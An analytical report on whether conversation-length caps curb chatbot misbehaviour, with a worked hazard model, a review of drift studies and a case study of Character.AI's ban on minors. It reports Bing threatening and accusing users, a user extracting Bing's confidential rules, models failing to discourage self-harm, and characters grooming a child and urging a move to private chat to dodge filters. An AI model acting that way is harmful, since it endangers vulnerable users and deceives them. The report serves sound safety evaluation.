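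Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to that test, using real conversations. They collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, had current models reply to each user message, and then repeated this with earlier messages from the same conversation included. With 350 earlier messages (about 175 turns), the models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

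The effect varied by behaviour. In an analysis that controlled for how often the model's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship talk, such as romantic affection, by about 6. They lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about 4 points. The rates of flattery and active help with harm did not change detectably. A maker should therefore measure the onset rate separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

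The final messages stayed the same in this comparison, so the difference can't be explained by users saying worse things later in a conversation. But the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, so they added distress and delusion as well as length. Moore and colleagues had no long, neutral conversation history for comparison.

Moore and colleagues' replays also showed less misbehaviour than the original conversations. In the delusional category, 86% of the original replies showed the behaviour, compared with 50% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. GPT-4o had also written most of the original replies whose model was known. The researchers expected a gap because they had picked conversations that had gone badly, but the missing system prompts and memories may also have contributed. The comparison between short and long histories is more trustworthy than either rate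 alone.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line the first time they say they are suicidal, yet break its own safety rules much later in the same conversation.

A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the statement is good evidence that the problem existed. But OpenAI gave no rates and did not separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the distress in these conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new training had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Those tests used conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually,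 so a cap could have removed the warning signs.

### Long conversations that made models safer

*Persistent Personas?* found a change in the opposite direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. At the start, models were more likely to answer harmful questions with a persona than without one. Over conversations of more than 100 turns, the personas faded and the models refused more of the harmful questions, approaching the behaviour of models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave a violent answer to one question with no conversation history but flatly refused the same question after 102 turns.

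Even the longest conversations fitted within the models' context windows. The personas faded faster in conversations made up of ordinary tasks than in those made up of questions about the character. Larger models lost less of the persona but still lost some. In the conversations about the character, the models also began to refuse harmless questions more often, so more refusal was not always an improvement.

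This is consistent with the experiments on pressure and distress, because the users in these histories asked for recipes or about favourite books and didn't push the model towards anything. In these conversations, the models went back to their default behaviour, which happened to be safer than the persona. If a chatbot's fault comes from the character its system prompt describes, long neutral conversations may make the fault less likely, and a cap would keep returning the user to the point where the character is strongest.

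Conversation length may have no effect when all the conversations are short. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, compared conversations of up to 6 turns with conversations of 7 to 11 and found no reliable difference for any of 11 models. Only 38 of its 200 conversations were in the longer group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Models can also drift without a human user pushing them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model talked, their replies started out similar to those of other models and gradually moved to a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did runs in which the models weren't assigned sides.

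When two different models talked, each usually moved toward the other's behaviour, but by different amounts. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means it reached its partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, and partners of some other models became more flattering.

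If chatbots behave like this with people, the outcome of a long conversation depends on both the model and the person, and a maker cannot reuse one model's onset curve for another. But Ko and Geiping studied only conversations between models, and most of the traits they measured were stylistic. A model can settle into an odd style without harming anyone.

### The short Bing exchanges

Some of the best-known Bing replies came from conversations far shorter than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Press accounts give the order of events in these conversations but not always a full transcript, so the turn counts below are minimums. *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Day, notes that the Post could not verify the screenshots.

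One user asked Bing for showtimes of the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out in December 2022. According to Fast Company Middle East, Bing replied that the film would not be out for another ten months and then insisted that it was February 2022. Firstpost reports that when the user objected, Bing said the user had the date wrong. When the user answered that their device also showed 2023, Bing suggested that the device might have a virus. It then accused the user of not being "a good user" and, towards the end, asked for an apology.

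Bing got the date wrong at turn 1, refused correction at turn 2, and offered the virus theory at turn 3 at the earliest. The accusation could have come at turn 3 or 4. A five-turn cap would not have prevented any of this, though it might have ended the quarrel sooner. The quarrel did need more than one turn, because the user had to object before Bing could refuse correction. But it started with the wrong date, and a correct date in the system prompt might have prevented the whole exchange.

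Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got a hostile answer even sooner. He had persuaded Bing to reveal its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, he asked what it knew about him. BGR's *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user* describes two screenshots. In the first, at turn 1, he asked what Bing knew about him and what it honestly thought of him, and its hostile answer, as quoted by Futurism, accused him of being a threat to its security and privacy. In the second, at turn 2, he asked whether its rules mattered more to it than not harming him, and it threatened him by replying that they did.

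Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reported that in a second conversation, Bing again called the user a threat, and he then asked whether it knew he might have the hacking skills to shut it down. According to 91mobiles, Bing threatened to expose his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or degree after he accused it of bluffing, which puts the worst reply at about turn 3.

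Search results are the most likely explanation for the first-turn hostility. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the time, reported that Bing threatened users when it found tweets about their efforts to probe its secrets. Von Hagen's conversation was only one turn long, but his question led Bing to search for him, and the results could have put an account of his attack on the chatbot into the context before it replied. Asking the same question with those results removed would have tested this directly.

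A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that unexpected answers could result from "the length or context of the conversation", so the company allowed for a cause other than length.

These cases prove that the onset rate at turns 1 to 3 was above zero. They don't show how high it was, because people shared the strangest replies out of an unknown number of ordinary ones. The rate may well have been much higher at turn 15. If so, Microsoft was right about long sessions, but the cap still could not have stopped the replies von Hagen received.

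### What "depends on length" can mean

People say that misbehaviour "depends on length" to describe several different situations, and a cap helps much more in some of them than in others. The logs and the replay test together are usually enough to distinguish them.

| Result of the tests | Likely cause | What a length cap does |
|---|---|---|
| The onset rate is the same at every turn | Every turn carries the same risk | Prevents no onsets if users start again, but shortens sessions that have gone wrong |
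| The onset rate rises in the logs, but the same message gets equally good replies after any history | Different users or different messages in long sessions | Interrupts those users, who can carry on in a new session |
| Replies are worse after a long neutral history | Length itself | Removes the cause |
| Replies are worse after a long emotional or hostile history, but not after a long neutral one | Accumulated content | Clears that content, which may return within a few turns |
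| Bad replies are common on the first turn | The user's message, the search results or the system prompt | Does not prevent the fault |

Published evidence suggests that the faults chatbot makers worry about most come mainly from the accumulated content of a conversation rather than its length. Drift varied by subject at the same maximum length, most of the damage from pressure occurred within six replies, and long uneventful conversations made role-playing models safer. The evidence that length itself causes misbehaviour is weaker, partly because few experiments on misbehaviour have included a long neutral history.

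If accumulated content causes the misbehaviour, a cap can still work well because it clears the bad content along with everything else. But the number of turns is only a rough proxy for that content. A cap low enough to stop a determined user by turn 4 will also interrupt someone who needs 20 turns to debug a program, even though the risk may not rise during that conversation. A maker could set different caps for different subjects or clear the context when a conversation turns hostile, but either approach needs a classifier that can recognise the dangerous cases in time.

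The same product can misbehave for several reasons. Bing was hostile to von Hagen on the first turn, and it declared its love to Roose during a two-hour conversation. A five-turn cap was a reasonable remedy for what happened with Roose, but preventing the hostility to von Hagen required changing what the search engine put into the context.

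## Choosing the number of turns: a worked example

Once a maker has measured the onset rate at each turn, it can use those rates to compare caps before imposing one. The example below uses invented rates. It follows one user who takes 60 turns whatever the cap and opens a new session each time one ends. A cap of 5 turns splits those 60 turns into 12 sessions, and a cap of 30 splits them into 2.

### The model and three cases

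Let *h*(*t*) be the onset rate at turn *t*, and suppose that once misbehaviour begins, every later reply is bad until the software clears the context. The probability that a session is still clean after turn *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

With a cap of *c* turns, a session goes wrong with probability 1 − *S*(*c*). Multiplying this by the number of sessions gives the expected number of onsets. Turn *t* is bad if the onset came at or before it, which has probability 1 − *S*(*t*). Summing these probabilities over turns 1 to *c* gives *B*(*c*), the expected number of bad turns per session. The share of turns that are bad is *B*(*c*)/*c*, or 1 minus the average of *S*(1) to *S*(*c*).

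| Onset rate | Onsets, cap of 5 | Onsets, cap of 30 | Bad turns, cap of 5 | Bad turns, cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every turn | 0.59 | 0.52 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% times the turn number | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| 2% at the first turn, then zero | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a constant rate of 1%, *S*(5) is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Each short session therefore has a 4.9% chance of going wrong, and the expected number of onsets over 12 sessions is 0.59. *S*(30) is 0.740, so each long session has a 26% chance of going wrong, and the expected number over two sessions is 0.52. The probabilities of a bad turn at turns 1 to 5 are 1.0%, 2.0%, 3.0%, 3.9% and 4.9%. They add up to 0.148 expected bad turns per short session, or 1.8 over 12 sessions. The same sum over 30 turns is 4.2 per long session, or 8.5 over two sessions.

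The short cap gives slightly more onsets because a session can go wrong only once, and long sessions spend more of their turns after that point. But the short cap ends episodes sooner. An episode, which runs from onset to the end of the session, lasts 3 turns on average under the cap of 5 and 16 under the cap of 30.

In the second case the rate climbs from 0.1% at turn 1 to 3% at turn 30. *S*(5) is 0.985 and *S*(30) is 0.625, so the chance of trouble per session is 1.5% under the short cap and 37.5% under the long one. The short cap makes episodes rarer and shorter in this case, because no session reaches the later turns, where the rate is highest. It cuts the number of bad turns by a factor of about 20.

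In the third case, a session can go wrong only at the first reply. The chance of that is 2%, and every later reply in the session is then bad too, so on average 2% of the 60 turns are bad under either cap. But the short cap makes the user start 12 sessions instead of two, so it produces six times as many bad sessions on average, each a sixth as long. If most of the harm comes from the first bad reply, as with a threat, the short cap makes things worse.

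So a cap can shorten episodes without making them rarer, and it makes them more frequent if trouble starts early. Models differ in when they fail. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a text version of the marshmallow test, in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat onset rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give in early, and Llama 3.1 8B had one peak early and another late. Overall, models took the small reward in 17.6% of runs, more than a third of the time at the first step. The task is artificial and the models are old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that risk rises with length.

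### How long misbehaviour lasts

The example assumes that a chatbot that has turned bad stays bad. Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Nardo treats a chatbot as a model that predicts what a character would say next. If the character has been polite so far, it may really be polite, or it may be a rude character pretending, which Nardo calls a "waluigi" after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. A single rude reply rules out the polite character, but a polite reply does not rule out the pretender. Nardo therefore conjectured that the model can switch to the bad persona but not back, and noted that in the published Bing conversations the chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again.

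A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023), calls this the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". Only this conjecture matters for a length cap. The Waluigi effect itself is the separate claim that training a model to have some trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

The Bing evidence for it is weak, since people published those conversations because they had gone wrong. Commenters on the essay also noted that the theory doesn't account for polite replies, each of which is some evidence against a pretender. In one commenter's toy example, the character is equally likely to be genuine or a pretender. A genuine character always answers A, while a pretender answers A or B with equal probability. The chance of a B at turn 1 is 25%. If no B has appeared yet, the chance is 17% at turn 2 and 10% at turn 3, and it keeps falling. Half of all conversations never produce a B.

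This matters for caps because a restart discards the reassuring evidence. Over 60 turns in the toy example, a cap of 5 turns would lead to 5.8 onsets, and a cap of 30 to only 1.0. If a B lasted until the restart, the shorter cap would still give somewhat fewer bad turns, 24 compared with 29.

Other commenters defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text, so in an endless conversation it eventually can't read the early evidence. This limit hardly affects a 30-turn session, which current models can normally read in full. Nardo conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable".

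Experiments give mixed evidence on whether behaviour steadily worsens as a conversation gets longer. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the persona depended mostly on the latest user message, and requests for bounded tasks, such as a checklist, kept the models close to the normal assistant. *Drift No More?* reports that drift levelled off and that models that had drifted beyond their usual level tended to move back towards it, which is also hard to reconcile with a one-way decline.

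*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) found much more persistence. In these tests, a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman compared the model's answers after this request with its answers in a clean context, using seven open models and two sets of questions. The request fully restored normal behaviour in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the history restored it in all 14. Deleting only the most forceful messages helped somewhat, but the effect disappeared only when all the pressure was removed. A neutral history of the same kind had almost no effect, so length was not the cause.

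Even here, persistence varied a great deal. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 93% under pressure. After the request, this fell to 11%, close to the model's clean level of 10%. On the other set, Mistral-7B's probability fell only from 92% to 75%, still far above its clean level of 9%. A maker can measure persistence for its own chatbot by counting how often a bad reply in the logs is followed by another.

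### Recovery, memory and users who leave

Suppose the onset rate is 1% and each bad turn has a 20% chance of being followed by a normal one. An uninterrupted episode then lasts five turns on average. Over 60 turns, the cap of 5 gives 1.4 bad turns and the cap of 30 gives 2.5, compared with 1.8 and 8.5 without recovery. The short cap still helps, but most of its advantage is gone because behaviour can now return to normal within a long session.

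Memory carried between sessions also weakens the cap. Suppose that after a session ends badly, there is a 50% chance that saved notes make the next one start badly. The number of bad turns rises to 4.1 under the cap of 5 and 11.8 under the cap of 30. If the trouble always carries over, both caps give 15.2 bad turns, the same as a single unbroken conversation of 60 turns. The increase is proportionally larger under the short cap because it relies on more restarts.

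A product that summarises the old conversation instead of clearing it may be in the same position. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long coding sessions, where the software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary. Drift hardly changed on average across 169 of these replacements. But in Shnaidman's tests, a neutral summary that left out the user's insistence restored normal behaviour in 11 of 14 combinations. A maker should therefore test the summaries its product uses before counting them as restarts.

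Some users will leave at the cap instead of starting again. With a constant 1% rate per turn, a user who leaves after one session has a 4.9% chance of an onset under the cap of 5 and a 26% chance under the cap of 30. The risk is about five times lower under the shorter cap, but the user also had 5 turns instead of 30, so the number of onsets per turn is about the same. If incidents fall after a company imposes a cap, it should check how much of the fall comes from people using the chatbot less.

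The people most at risk may be the least likely to end a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports on the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and attachment may cause both the romantic messages and the longer conversations. One of the 19 also carried the chatbot's personality between sessions by pasting a description of it into one new conversation after another.

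### What a cap costs

To count the useful conversations a cap would cut short, a maker needs logs from before the cap. It can draw a random sample of the conversations that ran past turn *c* and have people judge whether the later turns were useful and relied on the earlier ones. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 conversations pass turn 5, and 60% of the sampled ones meet both conditions. A cap of five turns would then cut short about 720 useful conversations, or 7% of the total. The other 480 or so had already gone wrong, changed subject or stopped being useful, so restarting them would do little harm.

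Microsoft defended its cap by citing the share of conversations that ran long, but that figure does not separate these groups. Logs from after the cap show how many conversations reached the limit, but not how long they would have continued without it. Simulated users are unreliable too. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service chatbots, real conversations had a median of 3 user turns and simulated ones a median of 6. A quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at 8 turns, the simulator's limit.

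Let *k* be the cost of one forced restart, measured in bad turns. If a restart is as annoying as one bad reply, *k* is 1, and if a bad reply is as harmful as 100 restarts, *k* is 0.01. The average cost per turn under a cap of *c* is then

(*k* + *B*(*c*)) / *c*.

A low cap makes the first part large because it causes frequent restarts, and a high cap usually makes the second part large. The best caps for the three cases are as follows.

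| Cost of a restart, in bad turns | 1% at every turn | 0.1% times the turn number | 2% at the first turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 turns | 3 turns | No cap |
| 0.1 | 5 turns | 6 turns | No cap |
| 1 | 15 turns | 14 turns | No cap |

The best cap depends far more on *k* than on whether the rate is assumed to be constant or rising. Choosing *k* requires a judgement about harm, which log data cannot provide. For a chatbot that sometimes becomes repetitive, *k* could be well above 1, but for one that sometimes encourages self-harm, it should be so small that the maker would do better to withdraw the function.

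Engineers face a similar problem when they decide how long to run a machine before replacing it. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) gives the classic formula, which has a single best replacement time if the failure rate rises without limit. If the failure rate is constant, early replacement gains nothing, since a new machine is as likely to fail as the old one. A cap can be worthwhile even then, because nobody replaces a failed chatbot session at once, and it keeps producing bad replies until the user or the cap ends it.

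A limit that responds to the conversation could disrupt users less than a fixed one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used the same formula for *S*(*t*) to study models whose users pressed them to abandon correct answers. They built a monitor that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alert before the failure, typically two turns ahead, in 76% of the conversations that failed, and a false alert in 19% of those that did not. They tested it only on 140 finished conversations of up to eight rounds, so it would need a trial on a real product.

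### Why the average user is a poor guide

Conversation lengths are very uneven. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of 3 turns for both a collection of ChatGPT conversations and one for Gemini, with means of 7.5 and 11.2 respectively. If 90 of 100 hypothetical conversations had 3 turns and the other 10 had 48, their mean and median would match those of the ChatGPT collection. A cap of 5 turns would interrupt only 10% of these conversations, but 57% of all turns would come after the fifth.

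Use is also uneven between people. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from ten people's long-term conversations, two people supplied 73% of the turns. The paper therefore reports each rate both for the pooled data and as an average across people.

Suppose 99 users take 5 turns each and one takes 600, with a constant 1% chance of onset per turn and a cap of 5 turns per session. The expected number of onsets is 0.05 for each light user and 5.9 for the heavy user, so the average of 0.11 describes neither. In the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, the median conversation had 14 messages, or about 7 turns, but the mean was about 82 messages. The 19 people in the study had exchanged more than 20,000 messages each on average, and a cap on session length does not limit that total.

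### Setting a first cap and raising it

The cost formula also gives a rule for raising a cap. Adding a turn lowers the average cost if the share of bad replies at turn *c* + 1 is smaller than the current average cost, (*k* + *B*(*c*)) / *c*. In the rising case with *k* = 1, the average cost under a cap of 13 is 11.1% and 10.0% of replies at turn 14 are bad, so the maker should raise the cap to 14. At turn 15, 11.4% of replies are bad, which is more than the average cost of 11.0% under a cap of 14, so the maker should not raise it further. The rule does not assume that misbehaviour lasts, because the maker can count bad replies at each turn directly.

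1. Use logs from before the cap to estimate the share of bad replies at each turn, separately for each kind of fault and for the heaviest users. If most onsets come in the first turn or two, look for another remedy.
2. Choose *k* for each kind of fault and write down the reasons, before seeing which cap they lead to.
3. Start at turn 1 and apply the rule until it says stop. If several faults matter, add their costs together. In an emergency with no usable logs, choose a cap below the turns at which the known cases went wrong, and treat it as provisional.
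4. Test longer sessions before allowing them, since a capped product yields no data on the turns beyond the cap. Replaying stored conversations to the current model, as Moore and colleagues did for *DelusionEval*, puts no user at risk.
5. Give a slightly higher cap to a small random group of users, and change nothing else for them at the same time. Random choice matters because volunteers for longer chats are likely to be the heavy users.
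6. Wait for enough sessions to reach the new turns. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at a turn takes about 3,000 sessions that reach it without a single bad reply there.
7. Raise the cap for everyone if even the upper end of the estimate for the new turns satisfies the rule, and then repeat from step 4. Stop when it no longer does. Go back to the previous cap if the estimate itself breaks the rule, or if bad replies become more common among the heaviest users while the overall average still looks fine.

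## Removing a feature for one group of users: Character.AI and minors

Character.AI removed open-ended chat for everyone under 18 on 25 November 2025, rather than capping conversation length. Adults kept the feature. The company had spent the previous year trying milder measures.

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Anyone can create a character on the service, give it a personality and publish it for others to talk to. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the child-safety group ParentsTogether Action on tests with child accounts, puts the number of user-made characters at about 18 million. When the group's researchers published their own character, it went live at once, apparently without a safety review. Nobody can check millions of characters by hand, so the company's protections have to work on the conversations or on the users.

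### From notifications to a ban

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to a character based on "Game of Thrones", according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Her complaint alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Other families also sued, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes claims that teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

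These are allegations, and no trial tested them in the cases that several families settled with Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. The settlement terms are confidential. OpenClassActions reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's suit in January 2026 and gave the parties time to finalise the deal. Jones dates the dismissal to October 2026, so the January dismissal was probably provisional.

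Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, tested Character.AI and repeatedly got advice that could lead to serious harm if followed. It recommended that nobody under 18 use the service.

The company introduced its first measures in December 2024. It added a separate model for under-18s, meant to keep characters from getting romantic with teenagers, and the notice after an hour of chat that TechRadar described. It also limited what teenagers could write to the characters and what the characters could reply. In March 2025 it added a weekly report for parents, showing how long a teenager had spent on the platform and with which characters. The report reached a parent only if someone added the parent's email address to the account, and ParentsTogether Action found that the sign-up process for teenagers did not offer this.

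Before Character.AI withdrew the feature from minors, it had tried giving them a separate model. Because that model had its own weights, it was closer to a repair than the notices and reports were.

Character.AI also tried a narrower feature restriction. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that accounts listed as belonging to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds could no longer open characters from "Twilight" and "The Hunger Games", or characters based on famous people. The block seems to have been incomplete or short-lived, because in tests that probably came later, ParentsTogether Action used child accounts to talk to characters based on the actor Timothée Chalamet and the American football player Patrick Mahomes.

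On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day, and the company told Fortune that this limit would shrink over the following weeks.

The first limit, two hours a day, was not much of a restriction for most people. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, cites a Justice Department filing that puts average use at two hours a day. That figure is from a year later, but if teenagers used the service about as much in 2025, the limit affected only those with above-average use.

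EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still reread their old chats and generate images within safety limits, in addition to the planned videos, stories and streams.

### How this differs from a turn cap

Unlike a turn cap, which applies to every user, Character.AI's restriction applied only to minors. It left the hazard unchanged for adults, who kept the same characters and models and faced no new limit on conversation length.

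Unlike a cap on conversation length, barring a group of users from a feature works regardless of when in a conversation harmful behaviour tends to start, as long as the company can identify those users. This seems to have mattered at Character.AI, where ParentsTogether Action's researchers sometimes met harmful behaviour within minutes.

But age is only a rough proxy for vulnerability, so the restriction does nothing to protect an adult who is as vulnerable as a teenager. Someone who turned 18 on the day of the ban, for example, kept full access.

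The restriction also depends on what counts as open-ended chat. Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots* describes this as back-and-forth conversation between a user and a chatbot. The Stories feature, in which a user picks characters and sets up a scenario for them, falls outside that definition, although a model still writes the text.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Stories let minors set up scenes of violence and of explicit and romantic relationships. If so, some of this content remained available to minors after the chat ban. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also describes a group chat on the service in which people talk with each other and with AI characters. A ban on one-to-one chat would still let minors talk with AI characters if it left a function like this open to them.

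### What the ban implies about the earlier filters

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI attributed the ban to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This stated reason does not depend on the filters or the teen model having failed.

That position is coherent because a filter works on individual messages. It can block a message that is sexual or describes a method of self-harm, but it has nothing to block when a lonely 14-year-old spends four hours a night in friendly conversation with a character and stops seeing friends. If the harm is dependence, better filters would not prevent it, and a company with excellent filters could still be right to end the chats.

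Character.AI's filters were not excellent, though. The best public evidence is the report by two child-safety organisations, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. Adult researchers set up five accounts for fictional children aged 12 to 15. They talked to 50 characters for 15 minutes each, then spent another 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 that could sustain a real conversation. They told each character the child's age within the first five minutes, so the age was in the conversation as well as on the account.

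In about 50 hours of conversation, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation, which included characters insisting they were human. A "Star Wars" character told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking antidepressants. At that average rate, a teenager who used the full two hours a day allowed in October 2025 would have received about 27 harmful replies daily.

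An ordinary teenager's rate was probably lower. The researchers work for groups that campaign on child safety, they picked characters likely to appeal to each child, and in some conversations they raised the sensitive subject themselves. They also had no adult accounts or accounts from before December 2024 for comparison. So the test is good evidence that the teen protections let a great deal through, but it can't show how much they stopped.

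One of the five children, Olivia, has since appeared in the bankruptcy case. The researchers gave her an age of 12 but registered her as 13, because Character.AI did not accept younger users, and had her tell each character that she was 12. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes her conversation with a character playing a 21-year-old man, who kept pressing for a sexual encounter. When the platform filtered one of his messages, he urged her to move to a private chat.

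According to Brinsa, the two groups sent their report to the bankruptcy judge in November 2026. The report dates from September 2025, before the company had announced the ban or its new age checks, so its Olivia test is evidence only about the filters and the teen model, not about whether the ban worked.

Legal exposure alone could explain the ban, regardless of how well the filters worked. The law firm Morrison Foerster commented that the timing, shortly after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, suggested a more pragmatic motive than safety. Garcia's suit was already a year old by then, so it does not explain the timing by itself, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the number of suits had grown over that year.

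A company facing such suits has a reason to withdraw the feature even if its filters almost never fail, because with millions of users a rare failure can still lead to a death and a lawsuit. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters worked. At most, it suggests that Character.AI did not expect its existing tools to reduce the harm, or the liability, to a level it could accept. Rates of bad replies on teen accounts before and after December 2024 would have been much stronger evidence.

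Kentucky sued Character.AI six weeks after the ban took effect, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* calls the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state.

### Finding out who is under 18

Until the ban, Character.AI relied on the date of birth that users typed in. ParentsTogether Action found no age verification as of August 2025. In a guide apparently written before the ban took effect, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned schools that users could easily enter a fake age.

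Character.AI announced an "age assurance model" together with the ban. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a repost of a report by The Verge, the model classifies users by the type of characters they choose to talk to, combined with other data from the site and from third parties. The company planned to run new and existing users through the model and move anyone flagged as under 18 to the teen version. The model is mainly meant to catch children who give a false age, since the stated date of birth already identifies the others.

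Character.AI's age model can mistake a minor for an adult, which leaves a child in the open-ended chats, or an adult for a minor, which cuts off someone the company didn't mean to restrict. A company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. No error rates for Character.AI's model appear to be public, so the figures below are invented. They are for an assumed 20 million users, 10% of them minors, which is roughly the share that SiliconANGLE reported.

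| Setting of the age model | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 200,000 | 900,000 | 33% |
| Catches 97% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 60,000 | 2,700,000 | 58% |

Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, even a small error rate among adults wrongly restricts many of them. With the stricter setting, most people flagged are adults. They need a way to prove their age, which usually means showing an identity document or their face to a camera, and some will leave instead. This pushes the company towards the lenient setting, which misses more children.

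The choice of characters is also an unreliable signal of age, because some adults like children's films and some teenagers look for characters meant for adults. The model has little data on a new account, so a child who signs up with a false date of birth may be able to use the open-ended chats for some time before it can identify them as a minor. A teenager who knows how the model works can also choose characters to pass as an adult.

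It is unclear whether many minors still reached open-ended chat after the ban. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that children could easily do so by entering a fake date of birth. This is plausible given how the system works, but it is an allegation and doesn't include the rate at which minors got through. No published test appears to have measured that rate since the ban.

Such a test would not be hard to run. Adult testers could register about 100 accounts as adults and use them as teenagers would, choosing characters from lists supplied by real teenagers. They would count how many accounts the model flagged and how many hours of open-ended chat each one had before the model flagged it. A second set of accounts, used by real adults as they normally would, would measure how often the model wrongly flagged adults. The second set is needed because a model that flagged everybody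 would get a perfect score on the first.

### The cost to attached users

Open-ended chat with a companion is harder to withdraw than most software features because some users are attached to the character, and the product encouraged that attachment. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back. The adult researchers all felt some compulsion to keep chatting longer than they had planned.

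Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban but warned that the company had not dealt with the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on its chatbots. Her warning is worth taking seriously because she had no stake in keeping the chats open.

Futurism's *Big Changes* collected reactions from users who described themselves as minors. They were worried, sad and angry, and they blamed parents, the developers and one another. One wrote, "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers," for not having used the AI normally. People who post about a change are not typical of those it affects, and nobody checked the commenters' ages. The comments therefore show that some users felt the loss, but not how many did or for how long.

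The clearest precedent is the removal of erotic role-play from Replika, an app in which each user has a single AI companion. Replika's maker, Luka, removed the feature without notice in February 2023, just after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Many users wrote that their companion had become cold or had been replaced by somebody else, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

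Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that users saw the change as a break in their companion's identity, as if the old one were gone. Users who saw it this way were more likely to mourn and to value the "new" companion less than the original. Follow-up experiments supported this explanation.

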